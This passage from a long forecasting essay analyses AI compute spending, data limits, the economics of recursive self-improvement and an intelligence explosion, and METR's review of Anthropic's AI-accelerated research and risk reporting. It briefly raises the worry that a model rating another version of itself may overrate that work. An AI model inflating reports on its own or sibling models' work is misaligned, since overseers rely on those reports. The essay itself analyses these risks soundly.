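The spending is already straining company finances. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. This happened for the four companies above combined. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 13% of its market value after reporting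 its results. Bank of America's estimate for 2027, as reported by LaC News24, is up to $1.16 trillion, less than the $1.3 trillion in the table.

Investors may still keep paying. Todd found that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. If revenue at least triples each year, lenders have good reason to cover the gap between revenue and spending for a while.

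Progress wouldn't stop if spending levelled off, because each year a dollar buys about 30% more computing power and new chips add to the old ones. With flat spending from 2026 on, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about sixfold in four years, compared with 39-fold if it grew 2.5x a year. A leading training run could grow faster than the stock by using a larger share of it. If its share rose fivefold, from 2.5% of the world's chips to 12.5%, the run would be 29 times as large after four years.

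If algorithms also improved 3x a year, effective compute would rise by 3.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.7 if training compute kept growing 5x a year. That would still be enough to reach John Crox's central estimate, which is about three orders of magnitude above the best models of late 2026. But algorithms might not keep improving at that rate, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

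### Training data

Training compute grows in proportion to model size times dataset size, so a developer who enlarges both by the same factor needs 25 times as much data for a run with 625 times the compute. Datasets for general-purpose models have lately grown 2.7x a year, which would be more than enough, but good text written by people is becoming scarce. Epoch AI expects developers to supplement it with images, video, sound and synthetic data generated by models.

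Developers can use computing power to make training data by having a model generate it and checking the output. Without the check, the process would be circular. For a maths problem, the model makes many attempts, a program compares each answer with the correct one, and the developer trains the next model on the attempts that succeeded. That model can solve harder problems, which provide the next batch of data. This method has eased the data shortage since the 2024 study, which appeared just before the first reasoning models.

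They still need a supply of worthwhile problems whose answers a program can mark. These are plentiful in programming and mathematics but scarce in work that is hard to score, and Epoch AI expects demand to grow for specialist data on valuable problems. A lack of data probably won't stop training runs from growing before 2030. It is more likely to affect which abilities improve.

### Todd's four drivers

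In early 2025 Todd turned these limits into an argument about timing. He attributed recent progress to four drivers:

1. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. He expected its effective compute to keep growing 12x a year, so that by 2028 the total increase since GPT-4 would equal the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on this stage for its R1 model, and larger companies could afford a thousand times as much.
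3. Longer reasoning at run time. OpenAI's o1 could usefully think for about 100 times as long as the model before it.
4. Agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model a memory and tools and lets it act, look at the result and revise its plan.

Todd thought all four could continue until 2028 and perhaps until 2032. After that, each further step would become too expensive. A training run of the size he expected in 2028 would cost about $10 billion, which several companies could afford. The next tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions in investment, and the one after that trillions. AI chips would use over 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need over 40%. Researchers would also become scarce, because each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs more and more of them.

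Nearly two years later, his dates still look reasonable. Money has been easier to find than he might have feared, since four companies now spend over $700 billion a year. But chips are scarce and three of those companies are spending more than they earn, which is consistent with the limits being a few years away.

### Does newer compute buy less?

Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning yield less progress per unit of compute than pretraining did. If he is right, progress could slow even if compute keeps growing to 2030.

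In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 words of reasoning and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. The first gains were cheap because developers had spent so little on this kind of training. A large company can afford a thousandfold increase from $1 million to $1 billion, but another thousandfold increase would cost $1 trillion. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does.

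Longer reasoning has a different drawback, which is that a company pays for it with every answer rather than once, as with training. Each equal gain in accuracy also takes about ten times as much reasoning as the last. Todd cites an estimate that letting a model reason 100,000 times longer helps about as much as training it with 1,000 times more compute.

The main reply is that models quickly become cheaper to run. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, an answer that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,400 in three years. Reinforcement learning gets cheaper too, because much of its cost is running the model to produce attempts.

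This is a good reply for abilities that some expensive model already has. It is weaker for new ones, because part of the fall in prices is catch-up progress, which doesn't help the leading model. Rising chip prices also weaken it. On the other hand, Ord's argument implies that progress should slow once the cheap increases are over, but the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at about its post-2024 rate in September 2026. Perhaps they hadn't run out by then, or better algorithms were making up for their loss.

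### Why the yearly chance peaks before the limits

If inputs grow quickly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards, transformative AI is more likely to arrive in any given year before the slowdown than in one after it. In a year when developers have several times more compute than the year before, they try more things that they couldn't try previously and have more chances to find a new method.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that the effective compute needed for transformative AI lies within the next ten orders of magnitude, and considers every point in that range equally likely. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it rises by about 1.2 orders of magnitude annually, so the chance of arrival is about 12% each year. If growth slows to 3x a year after 2030, it rises by about half an order of magnitude annually, and the yearly chance falls to about 5%.

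On these assumptions, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 47%. That number depends on the guess of ten orders of magnitude, and a guess of twenty would halve it. The drop after 2030 doesn't depend on the guess, but it might not happen if AI takes over enough of the research to make up for the missing compute. Todd put the odds of AI with transformative effects by around 2030 at roughly even, and said his figure moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

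The same example shows how a forecast date can move back without any change in the forecaster's view of AI. At the end of 2026 the median is the middle of 2031. If four years pass without transformative AI, the forecaster has ruled out the earliest part of the range and growth is slower in the rest, so the median moves back five years, to the middle of 2036.

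## How AI research done by AI could bring the date forward

A company that finds a better algorithm gets a more capable AI model from the same chips, and that model can do more of the work of finding the next algorithm. If this loop is strong enough, it could keep progress fast after growth in chips, power and money has slowed, or make progress much faster before then.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them, or because research may need something that AI can't supply.

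AI systems already help to build better AI systems, but only to a limited extent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found improvements cutting the time to train a language model by 1%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff began pasting in short snippets of code written by chatbots in 2023, and began having agents write and edit whole files in 2025. But people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026).

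### Why short forecasts depend on the loop

A steady trend would be enough to reach some milestones by 2030, such as completing half of year-long software tasks. It would probably be too slow to make AI reliable at real work of that length by then, or to bring it to the same level in fields where it is further behind. So forecasts that AI will do most cognitive work by 2030 usually depend on progress speeding up.

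Two of the best-known short forecasts, *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, expect AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself, as Whitfill and Wu note. The November 2026 update by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasts of an Automated Coder depend least on this self-improvement, because that milestone comes before AI has taken over the rest of the research.

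### The growth equation

Economists use a standard equation for how research improves a technology. For AI software it is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

- A is the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, developers need half the training compute for the same result.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- R is research effort.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- φ (phi) is the effect of past progress on further progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder than the last.
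- λ (lambda) is at most 1. It is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

The returns parameter r combines the last two:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

Roughly, r is how many times the software's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI can replace human researchers, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the problems getting harder, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Doublings take longer and longer if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the first outcome as potentially hyperbolic growth and the second as gradual deceleration.

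The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency would take if AI had taken over all the research, the number of chips stayed fixed, λ were 1, and the first doubling took two months. Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain, roughly the gain still needed to reach John Crox's central estimate of what full automation requires.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
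|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9 years |
| 1 | the same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 13 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 7 months |

Algorithms today are often assumed to improve 3x a year, and at that rate a thousandfold gain would take more than six years. Full automation would make a huge difference even with r at exactly 1, because the two-month start already assumes much faster progress.

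When r is above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth of this kind is harder to get than such models suggest, because it takes time to train and test a new model before it can do research. Such growth requires that time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes at least three months, at most sixteen fit into four years. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but the last rows of the table would be too optimistic.

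### How large is r?

Nobody knows whether r is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and found it plausible that r is high enough for progress to accelerate. In later work with Thomas Houlden, Davidson used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Under the assumptions in the table above, ten doublings would take about five months if r is 3.6 and about 3,000 years if it is 0.4.

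Part of the evidence comes from other kinds of software, for which researchers have longer records. Whitfill and Wu call it "imperfect and mixed". Estimates for AI itself are no firmer. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is simply the ratio of their growth rates:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year. They also collect published estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, which give very different values of r:

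| Estimated yearly improvement in algorithms | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5x (pretraining, leading models) | 0.8 |
| 3x (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 10x (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

The published literature therefore supports both a feedback loop that fades quickly and one that explodes. Estimates of research effort are also unreliable, because outsiders mostly have headcounts that mix researchers with sales and office staff, and they have no data on what companies spend running AI to do research. Efficiency and effort have also risen together for years, so it is hard to tell how much of the efficiency gain came from the added effort.

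The other inputs to Davidson and Houlden's estimate have a similar problem. One critic noted that half the evidence for how much automation would speed up research came from guesses by five employees of AI companies, and found no justification for the assumed loss from working in parallel. A central value of 1.2 is reasonable as a guess, but it is too close to 1 and too uncertain for a forecaster to treat acceleration as the default.

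### When part of the work stays slow

Long before AI can do all of the research, it will do some parts much faster than others, and the slow parts will limit the total. If AI speeds up a share p of the work s times, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If half the work in a project is coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old time, a speed-up of only 1.8x. If AI makes four fifths of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 3.6x.

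| Share of work sped up | Sped up 10x | Sped up 100x | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 17x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

When AI does 80% of the work, making it another ten times faster helps less than having it do 95%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a growth model on this distinction. In the model, better technology both increases the research done per unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

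The formula underestimates the speedup in one way, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. When writing code takes almost no time, a team can write elaborate tests it would once have skipped, which might save it some hard thinking. But the formula overestimates the speedup if the slow tasks get longer, for example because someone has to review ten times as much code.

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the software itself. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would only halve. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Either limit could produce what they call a growth spurt, a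 real acceleration that then stalls.

### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Researchers test whether an idea works by training models with it, which requires a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

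Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how serious this is. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily researchers can make up for missing compute with more thought. The conditions for a software-only intelligence explosion, one with no extra hardware, depend on σ. In the table, γ (gamma) is the weight of compute in research.

| σ | Compute and researchers | Condition for an explosion |
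|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | can largely replace each other | φ + λ > 1, the same as r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | can partly replace each other | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | need each other | φ > 1 |

In the middle case, r has to be above 2 instead of 1 if compute has half the weight. When σ is below 1, the available chips limit research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ above 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers would already have been producing accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

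The bottleneck formula is the special case in which σ is one half. It also shows how a short timeline is possible without an explosion. If experiments make up a fifth of research effort, progress could still become up to five times faster, and a few years at that pace would be enough for many forecasts to come true.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace compute. They then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments get more expensive as the models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't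 allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. In a 2026 paper with Cunningham, Whitfill and Wu call the findings inconclusive.

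Those who expect an explosion can reply that good researchers learn from small experiments and extrapolate. This probably helps, but a fixed advantage isn't enough. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest models are always as informative as full-size ones, a company can run a thousand times as many, which raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. To escape the ceiling, AI has to keep getting better at extrapolating.

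Newer evidence from inside one company gives more support to those who expect rapid progress. METR investigated Anthropic in October 2026 and foresaw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, including in compute for experiments, though Zvi quotes METR's warning that it isn't confident in this assessment. The assessment also covers only a year, during which Anthropic will keep adding chips.

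Compute can limit the loop at another point. Some algorithms may help only in very large training runs, as the gap between the 1.5x and 2.5x estimates above suggests. AI researchers could then discover excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use. Cunningham and colleagues note that the gap could also exist because researchers expected large runs and looked for algorithms that suit them. If chips became scarce, they might look for other kinds.

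### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply the strengths of the links in the loop:

r × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They take r to be 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. A 15% gain in research productivity produces a 15% gain in software efficiency, which adds about one more point, and so on.

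Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but is getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

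The conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people are only one input to research. If labour counts for half of research effort, the gain is about 4% a point, far below the threshold. But if algorithms improve 10x a year and r is therefore 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9%. The estimate also averages over a period that began when coding agents hardly helped, so the most recent points on the index may have been worth much more than the early ones.

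A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9%, a one-point gain from any other source, such as a larger training run, leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a different model. Progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, and a loop can cross the threshold before anyone notices a speed-up. Companies that share their improvements can also cross it together when none of them would alone. Measuring a doubling of pace is therefore not enough to tell whether the acceleration will continue.

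The acceleration may also stay limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to speed up at first in work whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in abilities useful across the economy. AI could then become very good at making training more efficient while improving slowly at managing or nursing. That would bring forward the Automated Coder much more than transformative AI, unless the improved systems discover something general, such as a way to learn new jobs from little experience.

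Some of the most prominent people in the field now treat an intelligence explosion as a possibility to prepare for. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, on some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

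The list of names shows that concern about an explosion extends well beyond a few forecasters, but it is weaker evidence that one will happen. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent of their work on r, and a date for automating research projects doesn't show whether progress will accelerate afterwards.

### From four years to fifteen months

If the pace of AI progress doubles and stays there, a milestone that was four years away at the old pace will be two years away.

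If the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles smoothly every year, the wait is much shorter. With D years of progress remaining and a starting pace of m, it is:

t = log2(1 + D × ln 2 / m)

For D = 4 and m = 2, this gives 1.25 years. The table compares these cases with one in which the faster growth lasts only a year.

| Wait at the old pace | Steady 2x | Starts at 2x, doubles every year | 2x for one year, then the old pace |
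|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 15 months | 3 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 26 months | 9 years |
| 20 years | 10 years | 3 years | 19 years |

If the pace of AI research keeps doubling, even a milestone that was twenty years away arrives within four. The forecast then depends almost entirely on whether the doubling continues, and it hardly matters whether AGI was originally five or fifteen years away. If the acceleration is only a one-year spurt, how far away AGI originally was matters nearly as much as before.

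A starting pace of 2x is no longer far-fetched, since it is METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026. Continued doubling is a much bigger assumption. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among experienced forecasters. The accelerating case in the table passes three times the old pace in about seven months.

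The pace in these examples is the pace of AI progress as a whole, which speeds up less than any one researcher or task. Faster research also can't shorten every delay. If one of the four years is spent building data centres and completing training runs that research can't speed up, doubling the pace of the rest gives a total of two and a half years instead of two, and the accelerating case takes about two years instead of fifteen months.

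## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Anyone whose forecast relies on AI speeding up AI research needs to know how much it already does so. People cite three numbers: the share of code that AI writes, how much more a researcher gets done with AI (the researcher's uplift), and how much faster AI progress as a whole has become. The forecaster needs the third, which is usually the smallest and the hardest to measure. The best evidence on it comes from inside one company, Anthropic.

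### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data, which Zvi lists from METR's summary. It included:

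- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in each area of work
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- surveys in which each team estimated its own uplift
- lines of code, and spending on running AI agents
- internal documents on research that AI had contributed on its own

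Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and could redact anything non-public from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and they did depend on it.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

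The public therefore has to take a lot on trust. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Fast progress might attract investors or alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred. By Zvi's account, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour. Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR wrote that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

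### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team, though most of the project's staff accepted the doubling.

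The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures performance on benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This result depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7x in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

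The 95% interval covers only statistical noise. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9x. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggested that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

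The estimated acceleration may be too high, because Anthropic's progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If its earlier models improved a quarter faster than their scores suggest, an acceleration of 1.9x becomes about 1.5x. METR acknowledges this, but also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Together, these results are much stronger evidence for some acceleration than for a doubling of the pace.

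### From lines of code to progress

Some of Anthropic's other figures are much larger. *When AI builds itself* reports that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024, and that AI wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026.

The share of code that AI writes does not show how much faster the work gets done. If a programmer who used to spend an hour writing a program now spends an hour describing it to an AI and correcting the result, AI's share of the code rises from zero to nearly 100%, but the job takes just as long. An eightfold increase in the amount of code is more informative, but it does not mean that research is eight times faster, because researchers also read, plan, run experiments and talk to one another.

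A METR researcher has used a standard economic model to convert the increase in code into uplift:

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If coding took up half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. This estimate hardly changes if code is assumed to substitute more or less easily for other work. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less time coding, so they could have produced eight times as much only if AI had made coding enormously faster. The time this frees for thinking makes up for the low value of the extra code. But the estimate depends on people dividing their time sensibly and on new code being as useful as old code, and some METR colleagues of the researcher who made it disagree with his conclusions.

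Both assumptions may be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. People also ask AI for charts, tests and tools they would not have bothered to make by hand, and these may add little to the research.

Getting from researchers to progress takes two more steps. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses this rough equation for software:

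software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

An uplift of 2.8x with the same number of chips makes software progress 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Models also improve because companies keep enlarging their training runs. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms normally improve 3x, software accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute. The last column of the table therefore gives a much smaller speed-up than the others.

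| What the eightfold increase in code consists of | Useful code | Researcher's uplift | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code as useful as before | 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.3x |
| The same, but coding was only 30% of the job | 8x | 1.9x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| AI needs 1.8 times as many lines | 4.4x | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| AI needs 1.5 times as many lines, and half the remaining code is useless | 2.7x | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.1x |

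So an eightfold increase in code could mean AI progress has sped up by only 10% to 30%. These figures exclude any help AI gives with work other than coding, and they end in June 2026, before the unreleased models behind METR's estimate had finished training.

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's equation, a real twelvefold gain in productivity would make software progress 3.9 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because someone who finishes a task 12 times faster doesn't make the whole company 12 times faster.

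### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup in Anthropic's progress. If so, the speedup must have come from software, and software progress must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress. At the growth rates in the table, doubling the rate of overall progress would require software to improve about 3.5 times as fast as before. METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as it advances and progress depends heavily on larger training runs.

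The code figures don't explain a speed-up of that size. AI may have helped a great deal with other work, or the newest models may have helped far more than those from the spring. Anthropic also hired people and bought chips for experiments. Or the index may overstate progress.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the AI-attributable acceleration (the factor by which using AI raises the overall pace) is 1.8x. The same share gives 1.24x for METR's low figure for total acceleration (1.3x) and 2.6x for its high figure (3x).

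Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for the tests. If researchers get three times as much done and the company also triples its compute for experiments, Greenblatt's equation implies that software progress becomes 3 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times from the uplift alone. Measured in doublings, 55% of that gain comes from labour and 45% from chips. If 45% of what METR credits to AI is also due to chips, AI's share falls from 80% to 44%.

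METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this, because a company can buy more chips for experiments without enlarging its training runs any faster. AI arguably still caused the acceleration if it was the reason for buying the chips, but a forecaster has to separate AI's contribution from that of the extra chips to predict what will happen when chips become scarce. At 44%, AI's contribution to a doubled pace would be about 1.4x, and continuing at twice the old pace would require the supply of chips for experiments to keep growing quickly.

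METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips or any other limit would significantly slow progress in the next twelve months. But its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding, so it is the hardest of METR's conclusions for outsiders to use.

### What Anthropic says about itself

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

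Two data points are too few to predict a precise date. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 95% in about January 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 95% in about March 2027. The last few per cent may also be much harder than the first 25%, since they probably include choosing what to work on.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a model may overrate work done by another version of itself. Human spot checks could correct that, but the share still wouldn't measure how much AI speeds up research. A reader commenting on a Redwood Research post pointed out that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If Anthropic has Claude run a thousand experiments that it would never have assigned to a person, Claude's share goes up even though Claude hasn't replaced anyone.

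Counting only the work that AI leads can also understate the speedup. If AI led 26% of a fixed set of tasks and finished them instantly, the whole set would get done only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also speeds up work that people lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR that this assistance was still the main way AI accelerated research. They saw signs that work AI does entirely on its own would soon matter more.

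Anthropic has also commented directly on its pace. In April 2026 it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its risk report of 14 August, which covers February to July, it said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but it was less confident in that rating than before because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models.

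METR also read a private version of the report, which differed from the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded overall that the public report understated the acceleration.

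METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, saying the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

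In May, METR (2026) had criticised the previous risk report, from February, on similar grounds. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

Anthropic's public statements about its pace have therefore tended to lag behind the evidence it had. This is some reason to doubt that the company is exaggerating, but it doesn't make the company's ratings of Claude's work reliable. On 5 November McCandlish said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it was hard to say by how much. He promised that the company would publish its analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under its safety policy.

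### OpenAI and Google

In *Research acceleration*, its post of 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

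This milestone is defined by what the system can do and does not measure how much faster OpenAI now improves its models. It also seems hard to reconcile with the company's October figures, which show that agents working alone completed only 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. But the definition allows for human direction, so an agent could qualify as an intern even if it fails most such tasks on its own.

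Alphabet has said that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This shows that Google's engineers use AI heavily, but it is not a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up Google's research. Anthropic's much larger increase in code may correspond to only a modest increase in overall progress.

Neither company has published anything comparable to METR's assessment of Anthropic. OpenAI's version of the capabilities index has risen only slightly faster than the public trend since August 2025, so Anthropic may be an exception. Anthropic might have caught up from a slow start, or found an algorithm that others already had. But public data leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic's acceleration was much harder to see before METR included its unreleased models, so OpenAI could have a similar acceleration that its public models don't yet show.

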